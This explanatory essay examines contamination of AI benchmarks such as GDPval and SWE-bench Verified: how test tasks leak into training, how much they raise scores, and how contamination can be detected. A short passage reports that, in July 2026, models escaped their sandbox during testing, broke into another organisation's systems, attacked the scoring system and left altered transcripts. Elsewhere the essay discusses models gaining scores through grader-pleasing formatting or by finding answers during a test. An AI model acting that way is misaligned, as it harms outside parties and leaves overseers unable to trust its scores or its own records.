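This protection is weaker if the model has seen the human deliverable. If a model reproduced the analyst's memo word for word, the grader would probably call the two identical documents a tie. A model that did this on every task would score zero if only wins counted, but 100 per cent if ties counted too. A real grader would notice two identical memos, though perhaps not two that made the same points in different words. Anyone worried about contamination would therefore want wins and ties reported separately.

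Comparing models with one another instead of with the professional's memo doesn't solve the problem of memorisation. A model that has memorised the memo can submit it against a competitor that has to write its own, and may win outright because the judge has no human version to check for copying.

The comparisons protect even less against a learned style. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders considered structure, format and appearance as well as correctness, and that Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance. Good formatting is useful in an office, but a model could learn to put a bold recommendation, a neat table and a short list of risks in every memo, regardless of what the delivery dates show.

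Some evidence suggests that developers can raise the score deliberately. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to test whether it could improve on GDPval, and its score rose. The announcement doesn't give the size of the gain or describe the training material. Without further training, a package of changes that included instructions to check formatting raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points. Under the time formula, 5 points correspond to about 20 minutes per task, even if the model's analysis of the supplier is unchanged.

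## How do test tasks get into training, and how much do they raise scores?

Training can raise a test score in several ways, from showing a model the test itself to having it practise similar work. In controlled experiments with puzzles and coding tests, training on copies of the test items raised scores by roughly 10 to 20 points. There is less evidence on office work, where the best-documented gains come from training sets that resemble a test without copying it.

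### Five kinds of contamination

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types by the safeguard each one defeats. This table illustrates each type using the packaging memo.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | A developer trains on the test memo with the company's name changed | Keeping the test private and removing copies from training data |
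| Derivative | The material behind the item | The food company sells an archive that contains the original emails and orders | Tracing where the material has been, or writing items that combine several sources |
| Temporal | What happened after the events in the item | The task asks whether the supplier will raise prices, and the model has read later news reports | Asking about events that were still undecided when training ended |
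| Distributional | The pattern that many items share | Hundreds of training memos contain a false on-time figure | Changing details that shouldn't matter and comparing the scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | The model searches the web and finds the rubric | Isolating the model and reading the record of what it did |

The main safeguard against each type of contamination does not stop the type listed after it, so a private test set stops only direct contamination. For example, keeping the packaging task private gives the test owner no control over who buys the food company's emails.

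Angulo and colleagues count earlier access to test tasks as contamination only if it lets a model reach the score without the ability the score is supposed to measure.

The scheme is useful for thinking about safeguards but hard to apply consistently. When two outside coders used it to record what published evaluations disclosed, their median kappa was 0.21, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. None of the 41 documents in the audit addressed all five types.

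### Exact copies and SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a real problem report from an open-source software project and must repair the code. The repair succeeds if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI released this 500-problem set in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, and developers came to report scores on it for most major models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and urged other developers to do the same.

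OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: some of the hidden tests reject correct repairs, which makes scores too low, and models have seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which inflates them.

OpenAI found the faulty tests by auditing 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 per cent had serious flaws. In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests required specific details in the code, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the description left out.

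OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole test. But it means that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4 per cent, are flawed. The best published score had already reached 80.9 per cent, and the highest fair score would be 83.6 per cent if nobody could pass those 82 problems without inside knowledge.

OpenAI tested separately for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. For some problems, each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task. Gemini needed only a task's ID to do this. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints.

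These results show that the models had seen some of the test, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems the models reproduced or what they would have scored without having seen them. The closest OpenAI comes to measuring the effect is reporting that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 points of the model's score. Some of those solutions may have been lucky guesses, and earlier exposure could also have helped with problems that had fair tests.

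In one of the 31, the hidden tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the software involved, added the setting around version 4.1. The model could have learned that from Django's public release notes without ever seeing the test, which would make the contamination derivative. The faulty test compounds the contamination problem because it rewards a model for knowing something that a fair test would not require.

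OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) note in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro at its release, when comparable models scored above 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, so the gap doesn't measure contamination.

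Olmo 3 is easier to investigate because its developer publishes the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logical reasoning test that the developer had used to evaluate the model. Its ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 per cent during reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copied puzzles probably caused the increase, but the other training material could also have contributed.

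For GDPval, this kind of direct contamination is possible but undocumented. In its announcement about SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI says that experts wrote the GDPval tasks privately, "reducing exposure risk". That fairly describes how the tasks were written, but 220 of them are now public, and OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether it removes those from its training data.

Outside researchers also have GDPval's official rubrics and the experts' deliverables, in addition to the requests and reference files. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports scores from the official rubrics on 201 of the public tasks. Pan and colleagues also used the rubrics, and compared their model's files with the experts' deliverables. A developer could therefore train a model on the public tasks and use the official rubrics to reward it.

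### Reworded copies

Developers usually remove test items from training data by searching for long runs of identical words. This method misses paraphrased problems and solutions written in a different programming language. Training on items that are equivalent to test items but worded differently is called soft contamination, and it can happen even after careful filtering. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test items raised the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4's.

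Spiesberger and colleagues searched for such equivalents in all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and 1 per cent of the rest. They turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each coding problem, they took the 100 training texts with the closest embeddings and had a language model judge whether any was equivalent.

Researchers found equivalents in training data for every problem in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises, and for 77.5 per cent of the competition problems they checked from the website CodeForces. When they checked only the closest text to each problem, the CodeForces figure fell to 28.4 per cent. A developer who reports little contamination may therefore not have searched thoroughly. Many of the equivalents probably didn't leak from the tests, since thousands of people have written the same beginners' exercises.

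To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of each test and then tested it on both halves. A stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.5, supplied worked solutions. The ranges in the table cover several ways of rewording the test items.

| Test | Before (%) | Exact copies: practised half / other half (%) | Reworded copies: practised half / other half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
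| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on mysteries it hadn't been trained on, so memorised answers can't explain the gain. It had probably learned the structure these mysteries share, since a program builds them all from the same kind of logical plan. Its score on another test of detective stories hardly changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that a model gets better at items like those in one test without getting better at the wider ability.

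The results on the other two tests, ZebraLogic and MBPP, complicate that conclusion. On ZebraLogic, rewording the tasks removed almost all the benefit of training on them, and one rewording method made the model worse. Training on reworded copies of MBPP also raised the score on HumanEval, a different coding test, from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent, which looks more like a real improvement in programming. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that their rewritten exercises were varied enough to teach something useful.

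Researchers also tested a more realistic mixture, since a developer would rarely train only on copies of a test. They trained one copy of Olmo 3 on 10,000 clean examples and another on the same set with 500 examples replaced by reworded MuSR items. The clean model scored 50.0 per cent on MuSR. The contaminated model scored 66.4 per cent on the half of MuSR it had seen in reworded form and 54.4 per cent on the other half.

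By those figures, contamination raised the score on the practised half by 16.4 points. The paper's text gives the gain as 12 points, which is the difference between the contaminated model's scores on the two halves. Either gain would be substantial. The 4.4-point improvement on the other half could easily be chance, because each half contains only 125 mysteries. In a repeat of the experiment with a different model, Qwen3-8B, the contaminated version scored 12 points above the clean one on the practised half and 1.6 points below it on the other half.

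The mixture may still be more contaminated than most real training data, because Spiesberger and colleagues based it on how often they found equivalents of MBPP exercises, which are unusually common. They found no equivalents of MuSR items in Olmo 3's data. Professional tasks may also have few equivalents, because few people have published a memo with the same prices, deadlines and delivery records as a given task. However, commercial developers often rewrite their training data, which creates more equivalents.

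An earlier method compares a model's scores on an existing test with its scores on new problems of the same kind, which avoids the need to search the training data. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems modelled on GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics. Some models' scores dropped by up to 8 per cent on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. But a model can do well on new problems because they follow a template it has learned. Angulo and colleagues cite later work in which models that scored highly on newly written word problems often failed when researchers changed the names or numbers, or added an irrelevant clause.

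School mathematics no longer challenges the best models, but the same reasoning applies to work samples. If a model does as well on a new supplier memo as on the old one, it probably hasn't memorised the old one, but it may still have learned to treat every supplier's on-time figure as exaggerated.

### Training sets made to match a test

Developers can now buy practice material designed to resemble a particular test. Snorkel AI, a data supplier, advertises thousands of tasks in more than 100 occupations in its *GDPval+ off-the-shelf dataset for real-world professional tasks*. Each task comes with reference files, an expert's solution and a weighted rubric, and most would take a person 5 to 10 hours. Snorkel describes the tasks as original work "in the spirit of GDPval" and invites customers to use them to "train and evaluate" models.

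Appen's *GDPVal Tasks* advertises 600 similar tasks, with more than 1,000 expected by the end of the month. Buyers get a perpetual, non-exclusive licence, so several developers can use the same tasks indefinitely. Neither supplier claims to sell GDPval's own tasks, so training on their products is more like practising on similar questions than seeing the test in advance.

Research groups have built similar training sets and measured how much they raise scores. Pan and colleagues used lists of what people do in different occupations, collected real files from the web and had a model write tasks and rubrics around those files. They then trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on 4,000 of these tasks. Its GDPval score rose from 32.4 to 45.3 after imitation training and to 51.0 after reinforcement learning.

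That put the small model ahead of one with nearly 60 times as many parameters, which scored 48.0. These scores come from rubrics, so they can't be compared with the win rates OpenAI reported for its own models. The small model also improved from 2.2 to 14.8 per cent on OfficeQA, a test of finding and combining information in documents. Pan and colleagues hadn't designed the training for that test, so the model learned something more general than how to satisfy GDPval's rubrics.

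Only a small part of the model's improvement can come from producing a file more often. It completed 86.8 per cent of tasks before training and 90.9 per cent afterwards. If unfinished tasks score zero, its average score on finished tasks rose from about 37 to about 56. If the quality of its finished work had stayed the same, the higher completion rate would have raised its overall score by only about 1.5 points.

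In *GraphForge*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the gains came from overlap with GDPval. Their training set drew on the same US government database of occupations as GDPval, so some overlap was likely. They compared 39,201 training files with GDPval's 260 reference files and found none in common. They also searched for shared runs of 13 words, reviewed the 20 closest matches by hand, and found only stray numbers and text from blank slide templates.

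Only 13 of GDPval's 44 occupations appeared in the training set. If the trained model had mainly learned about particular jobs, it should have improved most in those 13. Su and colleagues had a judge compare its work with the untrained model's on all 220 public tasks. Counting a tie as half a win, the trained model won 69.2 per cent of comparisons in the 13 occupations in the training set and 73.9 per cent in the others, a difference well within the margin of error.

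Su and colleagues conclude that the model learned transferable working skills. Its results on two other tests of office work support this conclusion, including a rise from 10.3 to 24.0 per cent on one built around spreadsheets. But a gain in unfamiliar occupations doesn't rule out distributional contamination. All 220 tasks have the same basic form, with a request, some files and a deliverable, and a model can learn what graders expect from that form whatever the occupation.

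*WorkFactory* (2026) describes a much larger training set, with 112,686 tasks in 612 occupations. Another model, GLM-5.3, supplied the solutions. For 94,077 of the tasks, it worked in "GDPval Stirrup", software whose name links it to the test. A model trained on those solutions may become familiar with the tools and working conditions as well as the work. The developers compared the wording of every training request with every test request and reviewed the closest pairs by hand. They found no reused tasks and no identical files.

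These checks are more specific than OpenAI's general statement about GDPval, but they cover only the material that each group added. Su and colleagues started with Qwen models, and nobody outside the company that trained those models can check what data it used. A model that writes training tasks and solutions could also have been trained on GDPval's public tasks and reproduce their content in different words.

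Researchers disagree on whether GDPval resembles the tasks used in this kind of training. Pan and colleagues call it "in-domain", meaning that it resembles their training tasks. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) calls the same 220 tasks "out-of-domain" for a model trained with rubrics on documents from ten fields. Both labels are reasonable relative to the training data, but a buyer could easily take "out-of-domain" to mean that the work was entirely new to the model.

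### Suppliers that write both training and test tasks

A supplier of training tasks can contaminate a test without passing on any of the test's tasks. Suppose the analyst who wrote the packaging task for a private test later takes a job writing training tasks. The analyst writes one about a bottle supplier that exaggerates its on-time figure, with a notice deadline mentioned only in a lawyer's email. The names and numbers are new, but a model trained on the bottle task learns where to look for the details that earn points in the packaging memo.

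Training tasks can come to resemble test tasks without anyone acting dishonestly. People who write many tasks develop habits, and a supplier may give all its writers the same instructions and rubric templates. A search for copied text wouldn't find this similarity. Keeping the test private wouldn't prevent it either, because writers would still carry what they know from one set of tasks to the other.

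Some suppliers both sell data and help build tests. Snorkel AI sells data called Senior SWE-bench+ and says it led the development of the related test. It also sells Frontier-Bench+ and describes itself as a core contributor to Frontier-Bench and a reviewer of it. Snorkel claims no such role in GDPval in its catalogue, but *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, says that Snorkel annotated GDPval's 220 public tasks and wrote 83 new ones for testing models in 36 further occupations.

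Snorkel AI sells GDPval+ for training and also tests models on it. Its *Grok 4.5 Testing Results* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 passed 29 per cent of about 2,000 GDPval+ tasks, compared with 22 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 21 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Snorkel doesn't say whether any of the three developers had bought GDPval+ or trained on it. The models also ran in different software, and Grok used its developer's own at the developer's request. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from ability, training on GDPval+ or software.

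This evidence shows that some suppliers provide both training and test material, but not how much this affects scores. A test owner could estimate the effect by recording who wrote each task. If models did better on tasks by people who had also written training material than on equally hard tasks by other people, a likely explanation would be that the models had learned those writers' habits. A supplier could reduce the risk by using different writers for training and test material.

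### Tuning against public tasks

A developer can fit a model to a test without training on it, by running the test on several versions of the model and keeping the one with the highest score. Part of that score will be due to luck.

Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the developer publishes only the best score, it will be about 3 points above the model's true level on average. With twenty versions, the average gap rises to nearly 4 points.

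Su and colleagues' experiments show how easily selective reporting could produce an apparent gain on GDPval. They further trained three copies of an already trained model, each on a different selection of the model's own work. In one setting, the copies' scores changed by +7.2, +34.1 and −9.0 Elo points, and none of these differences was statistically clear. Publishing only the second result would have suggested a 34-point gain, but Su and colleagues reported all three and called the results noisy.

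Research has also found selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. According to Landgrebe and Smith's summary of the research, some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

Anyone can run GDPval's 220 public tasks repeatedly, and Snorkel AI notes that OpenAI has released its automatic grader as an experimental tool. Developers can also tune the software around a model. In its comparison with Grok, Snorkel ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in a version of Stirrup tuned for tasks like GDPval's, after finding that the models scored higher with it than with their developers' own software. Similarly, OpenAI gained 5 points by improving the instructions.

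Tuning of this kind is documented for occupational tests, although nobody has shown that developers used it to exaggerate a published GDPval score. It can also be legitimate, since an office would want the best available software and instructions too. Pan and colleagues were stricter with their own model, evaluating the final version from training without using GDPval to choose between versions.

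### Finding answers during the test

A model that never saw a test in training can still find the answers while working on it. In search-time contamination, a model searching online comes across the test item with its solution. Angulo and colleagues treat this as one form of acquired contamination. In another form, the answer is already in the files the model receives. For example, a coding test may include a project's full history, from which the model can retrieve the original fix with a few commands. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which blocking access to later changes in the project's history lowered models' scores.

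The best-known measurement of search-time contamination comes from a 2025 study by Han and colleagues at Scale AI. Models with web search retrieved the test data and its answers from Hugging Face for about 3 per cent of questions on three popular tests. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 per cent, which would lower the score on a whole test by less than half a percentage point.

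That estimate may be too low for current models, which search for longer and are better at finding obscure files. It also covers questions with short answers, and nobody has published a comparable figure for professional deliverables. However, Artificial Analysis lets models search the web while they work on GDPval's public tasks, and Pan and colleagues also gave their models search tools. A model that searched for a distinctive phrase from a request could find the task on Hugging Face.

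Professionals can normally search the web at work, so turning search off makes the test less realistic. A tester could leave search on, block the sites that host the test, and check the record of each run for suspicious visits. Angulo and colleagues point out that this has to be done for every run, because the same model may find the answers in one run and not in the next. For the same reason, the owner of a test can't certify that it is free of search-time contamination.

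Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped from their sandbox and broke into another organisation's systems. OpenAI had relaxed their safety settings for the test. OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that they had attacked the scoring system. The investigators also found altered transcripts, so testers can't always rely on a model's own record of what it did. One incident is little evidence of how often this happens, and a model writing a memo has less reason to use hacking techniques than one whose task is hacking.

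### Would contamination raise scores more or less for office work?

The best measurements of how much exact and reworded copies raise scores come from coding and puzzles, where a program can check each answer. The effect is probably smaller for professional deliverables, because a leaked repair is enough to pass a coding test, while knowing the 88 per cent figure earns only 4 of the 15 points in the packaging rubric and wouldn't be enough to win a blind comparison.

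The effect could just as plausibly be larger. A model that has practised with the rubric can learn every item on it. The tasks in a professional test also tend to share one form. On MuSR, where the items follow a common plan, practising on half the test helped just as much with the other half. If GDPval works the same way, practice on a few hundred tasks could raise scores on all 1,320, including the private ones.

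The grader can also affect how much training raises scores. Su and colleagues used a model to score training examples, and tested it by damaging the files it was supposed to consult. Deleting a whole worksheet lowered the relevant score by 0.377 on a scale with a maximum of 1, but changing the numbers lowered it by only 0.022. Training on examples chosen by such a grader could teach a model to produce complete documents without teaching it to get the figures right, and its score would still rise on a test with a similar grader.

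Not every gain from practice should necessarily count as inflation. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that developers may want to include all common tasks in training, so that users rarely ask for anything unfamiliar. A food company would be happy with a model that had practised on 500 supplier contracts if its next contract was similar. But the company would have a problem if the supplier's on-time figure, usually wrong in the practice contracts, was correct in the next one and the real risk was a clause about minimum orders.

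A version of the MuSR experiment could measure the effect on deliverables. A developer would take a set of private work samples, write reworded versions of a random half, and mix them into the training data of one copy of a model. Professionals would compare work from that copy and from a clean copy with the experts' deliverables, on both halves and on tasks from a different source. At the rates OpenAI paid for GDPval, grading 1,980 comparisons for each copy would cost about $160,000 in total, less than the price of some company archives that developers are being offered.

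## Can anyone tell whether a model was trained on a test?

A developer can search its own training data for copies of a test, but outsiders usually have to judge from how the model behaves. The methods for this are unreliable. A 2026 audit found that three leading ones gave the right answer in 60 per cent of cases. For GDPval, a better check is to compare a model's scores on the public and private tasks. Only OpenAI can make this comparison, and it would miss any training that raises both scores equally.

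### Searching the training data

A developer can check whether its model trained on the packaging task by searching the training data for runs of words from the request. Outsiders can do this only for the few models whose data is public. For other models, they can search the collections of web text that many developers use. A match there shows that a model may have read the task, but the lack of a match doesn't rule out that the task was in data the developer bought or commissioned. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) cites an October 2024 review of 30 prominent models, which found that developers had published information about overlap between training and test data for only nine.

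The result also depends on the length of the run of matching words. A short run turns up stock phrases, while a long one misses a copy with a few words changed, and no length catches soft contamination. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) points out that two well-known analyses used different lengths and cleaning rules, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

A model can also complete a text that the search doesn't find in its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained on*, a 2025 conference paper, describes an experiment in which researchers removed matching passages from the training data and retrained models from scratch. The models still completed many of the texts word for word, probably because near-duplicates and shorter overlaps remained. Searching by meaning would catch more of these, but the researchers say in their conference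 slides that it is too expensive for trillions of words.

### Measuring a model's confidence

Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The tester feeds the model the text and records the probability it gives each word. Every model gives a high probability to common phrases like "please find attached". If a model also gives a high probability to "88 per cent" before it has been given the orders spreadsheet, the memo may have been in its training data. Some versions of the method therefore use only the least predictable words.

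The tester needs those probabilities, which developers of commercial models often don't reveal. Even with them, a single text gives only weak evidence. Braun cites a study of Pythia, a family of open models, in which membership inference did barely better than chance at distinguishing training passages from similar passages in the same collection that were held out of training.

Other studies reported better results partly because they compared old text with new. WikiMIA, a common test of these methods, uses Wikipedia articles about events before the model's cutoff, the date when its training data ends, as the training examples. The comparison articles are about later events. Braun built a classifier that told the two groups apart about 86 per cent of the time from differences in the text, without consulting the model. A method that does well on WikiMIA may therefore only be detecting the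 articles' dates.

Braun also looked for traces of training in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Other researchers had deliberately trained the model on questions from a reasoning test, repeating some of them 50 times. Braun found no reliable signal. One result looked significant, at p = 0.0075, but p rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in the baseline. Because the method missed known contamination, a negative result for another model would be weak evidence that the model was clean.

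### Marking the test in advance

The simplest way for a test's owner to prepare for this question is to add a canary string before releasing the test. Developers can search for this warning string and filter out any text that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, popularised the practice in 2022, according to *reasons to care about canary strings*.

A tester can also ask a model for the string. If the model produces it, it has probably read something containing it, though that could be a web discussion of the test instead of the test itself. A model that can't produce the string may still have trained on a copy of the test without it. Developers who train on requests and answers also often mask the requests, so that the model reads them but doesn't learn to predict them. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that masking dramatically affects whether a tester can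 recover a planted secret. A model's failure to produce a string placed in GDPval's requests would therefore be little evidence that it hadn't learned from the deliverables.

A watermark is harder to remove because it is spread throughout the test's wording. The test's owner has a language model rewrite the test while favouring certain words according to a secret rule, and a model trained on the result may pick up the same preference. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) explains that this preference is easier to detect when the trained model has fitted the marked text closely and the tester has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

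*STAMP Your Content* (2025) uses several watermarked rewordings of each test item. The owner publishes one, keeps the others private, and checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published wording than to the private ones. When a model had trained on a marked test four times, STAMP detected it and an earlier watermark test did not. The watermark can't be added to copies of GDPval that people have already downloaded. It also works by favouring certain words, so rewording a contract clause to include it could change what the clause means.

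### Testing the order of the items

For some tests, the published order of the items can show whether a model was trained on them, even if the test contains no added mark. A model trained on GDPval's public tasks as a single file might give the second task a higher probability after the first than after the ninth. The tester compares the probability the model gives the published order with the probabilities it gives shuffled orders. If the items have no natural order, a clearly higher probability for the published one is strong evidence that the model was trained on the file.

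But the method detects only training on the intact file. Braun notes that it misses items that reach the model one at a time or reworded, and *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) points out that it fails if the developer shuffled the items before training. A developer who used GDPval's tasks for reinforcement learning would very likely shuffle them.

### Comparing tasks from before and after the cutoff

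A model can't have trained on a task written after its training data ended. Roig describes how Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used this fact to test GPT-4 on programming problems from the website Codeforces. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 and none of those added later.

A drop that sudden is hard to explain without memorisation. Smaller drops are more ambiguous, since newer tasks may be harder or may involve software and rules that didn't exist before. Writing new tasks to match the old ones reduces this ambiguity, and Scale AI did this when it wrote GSM1k to match GSM8K. But Braun argues that a gap between scores on the two tests still doesn't show whether a model remembered particular problems or had adapted to GSM8K's format.

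### The 2026 audit

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three leading methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a test. It used 25 models whose training data was known well enough to check the answers, and the methods were correct in 201 of 335 evaluations.

LLM Dataset Inference combines weak confidence signals from many test items and compares them with signals from a set the model hasn't seen. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses another model to write the comparison set when no unseen set exists. CoDeC shows the model one item from a test before asking it to predict another. The example usually raises the model's confidence if the material is unfamiliar, so CoDeC treats a drop in confidence as a sign that the model was trained on the test.

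The totals below add up the results for each model and dataset. The last column gives the approximate score for always answering "not trained on it".

| Method | Correct outcomes | Always answering "not trained on it" |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | 96 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | 28 |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | 96 |
| All three | 201 of 335 (60%) | 220 |

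The comparison is a little unfair to CoDeC because it counts CoDeC's "uncertain" results as wrong. Always answering "no" would never catch a contaminated model. Still, only LLM Dataset Inference did better than that rule, and not by much.

Zarzecki and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. One is distribution shift, meaning that the suspect items differ from the comparison items for reasons unrelated to training. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 evaluations when both sets came from the same collection of text. But it wrongly identified all three sizes of the model OLMo 2 as having been trained on the training portions of MMLU and DROP, two question-answering tests. The error probably arose because those portions differ from the test portions in style or difficulty.

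The other cause is that most tests contain far less text than the collections researchers used to develop these methods. When Post-Hoc Dataset Inference used only 2,000 documents per dataset to generate a comparison set, a simple classifier could easily tell the real text from the imitation. The comparison therefore measured how poor the imitation was instead of whether the model had trained on the real text. Using nearly all the available text made the imitation much better and raised the number of correct results from 12 to 23 out of 32. GDPval has only 220 public tasks, although each is much longer than a typical test question.

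CoDeC gave high scores both to text the models had trained on and to text from the same source that had been held back from training. A high score could therefore suggest that a model had learned a type of material, but not which items were in its training data.

Zarzecki and colleagues ran every method with default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results. They also left out tests with free-form answers, such as memos and slide decks. They consider records of the training data's sources more reliable than statistical methods, which they recommend as supporting evidence.

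### How much a test can detect

A follow-up in August 2026 dealt with a question the audit left open. If a method finds no contamination, is the test clean or was the method too weak? Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the number of items needed to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting contamination, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm:

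m ≈ (2.49 / (α × e))²

Here α is the share of items the model trained on, and e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. A larger e means the method separates seen from unseen items better. If the model trained on 10 per cent of the test, the tester needs about 620 items when e is 1 and nearly 2,500 when e is 0.5.

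These figures are optimistic. In all nine settings that passed the checks on their main experiment, Shihab and colleagues found that the formula gave too few items, typically about 60 per cent of the number needed. Simulating the planned test gave safer estimates.

Shihab and colleagues also trained a small model on four copies each of questions and answers from a reading test. They measured how far the training separated these items from unseen ones, compared with a model that hadn't trained on them. The separation was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with shuffled words. Training on the answers alone left no detectable trace. The experiment covers one very small model, but the last result matters for work samples because a rubric can teach a model the facts of a memo without its wording.

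OpenAI is much better placed than an outsider to use such a test because it has both the models' probabilities and 1,100 private tasks to use as the unseen set. By the formula, with e at 1, it could detect training on as little as about 18 per cent of the public tasks. A developer that downloaded the public file would probably train on all 220, which would be easier to detect. But OpenAI removed details from the public tasks that could identify the experts who wrote them. If it didn't do the same to the private tasks, that difference could produce a false positive.

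An outsider testing a closed model has neither the probabilities nor the private tasks. Angulo and colleagues argue that the honest answer about such a model's exposure to the test is often "unknown", and their proposed reporting form allows that answer.

### What changes for professional work

All these methods are harder to use on work samples than on test questions. An outsider can't search the tasks that Appen sells to developers, or an archive bought from a closed company. Companies that buy the same material can also process it differently before training.

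Some file types also make membership inference harder. More than two-thirds of GDPval's tasks come with at least one reference file, and the files include spreadsheets, audio, video and engineering drawings. Membership inference scores a sequence of words or numbers, but a spreadsheet can become many different sequences, depending on whether the software reads it by row or by column and whether it includes the formulas. If a tester converts the orders spreadsheet differently from the developer, the model may assign a low probability to the tester's version even though it was trained on the same file.

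Training on a test is also harder to detect when the tasks have no fixed answer. A model that names the correct option in a multiple-choice question before seeing the options has probably seen the question before. But if a model recommends a one-year renewal with a penalty for late deliveries, as the analyst's memo did, it may have remembered the memo or reached the same sensible conclusion on its own, because a good model's work should resemble an expert's.

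GDPval contains some accidental markers. Patwardhan and colleagues say that the names of private individuals in the tasks are fictitious. If a model produces one of these names when given only the start of a request, it has almost certainly seen the task or a discussion of it. But a supplier that rewrites the task will probably change the names first, and details such as the 88 per cent and the 30 June deadline could also appear in unrelated documents.

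### Comparing GDPval's public and private tasks

Comparing a model's scores on the public and private tasks is one way to look for the effect of contamination without examining the training data. A model that trained on the 220 public tasks should do better on them than on the roughly 1,100 private ones. The first step is to work out how large a gap could arise by chance.

Suppose the model wins a share p of the tasks, with one independent verdict per task. For n₁ public and n₂ private tasks, a gap is significant at the 95 per cent level if it exceeds

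1.96 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

With p at 0.5, the square root comes to 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points, so the gap must exceed about 7 points. The threshold grows quickly for smaller groups:

| Comparison | Public tasks | Private tasks | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 220 | 1,100 | 7.2 points |
| One sector with five occupations | 25 | 125 | 21.5 points |
| One occupation | 5 | 25 | 48.0 points |

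A model that wins 48 per cent of the private tasks for purchasing agents would have to win all five public ones to pass the last threshold, and the formula is only a rough guide with so few tasks. Someone who checked all 44 occupations separately should also expect about two false alarms.

Averaging OpenAI's nine comparisons per task reduces noise from differences between graders and between the model's attempts. If the nine comparisons were independent, the threshold for the full set would fall to 2.4 points. But they share a task, so the real threshold is between 2.4 and 7.2 points.

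A smaller gap could still reflect a real effect. With one verdict per task, a true advantage of 5 points on the public tasks would reach statistical significance only about 27 per cent of the time. The true advantage would have to be about 10 points for OpenAI to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

### Allowing for difficulty

The public tasks also seem to be slightly harder. Experts rated their difficulty at 3.32 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.20 for the full set, and estimated that they take 9.5 hours on average, compared with 8.6. Since the full set includes the public tasks, the private ones must average about 3.18 and 8.5 hours. Models in the 2025 results did worse on longer tasks, so an uncontaminated model might score a few points lower on the public set. A contaminated model could then score the same on both sets, because the leak would offset the extra difficulty.

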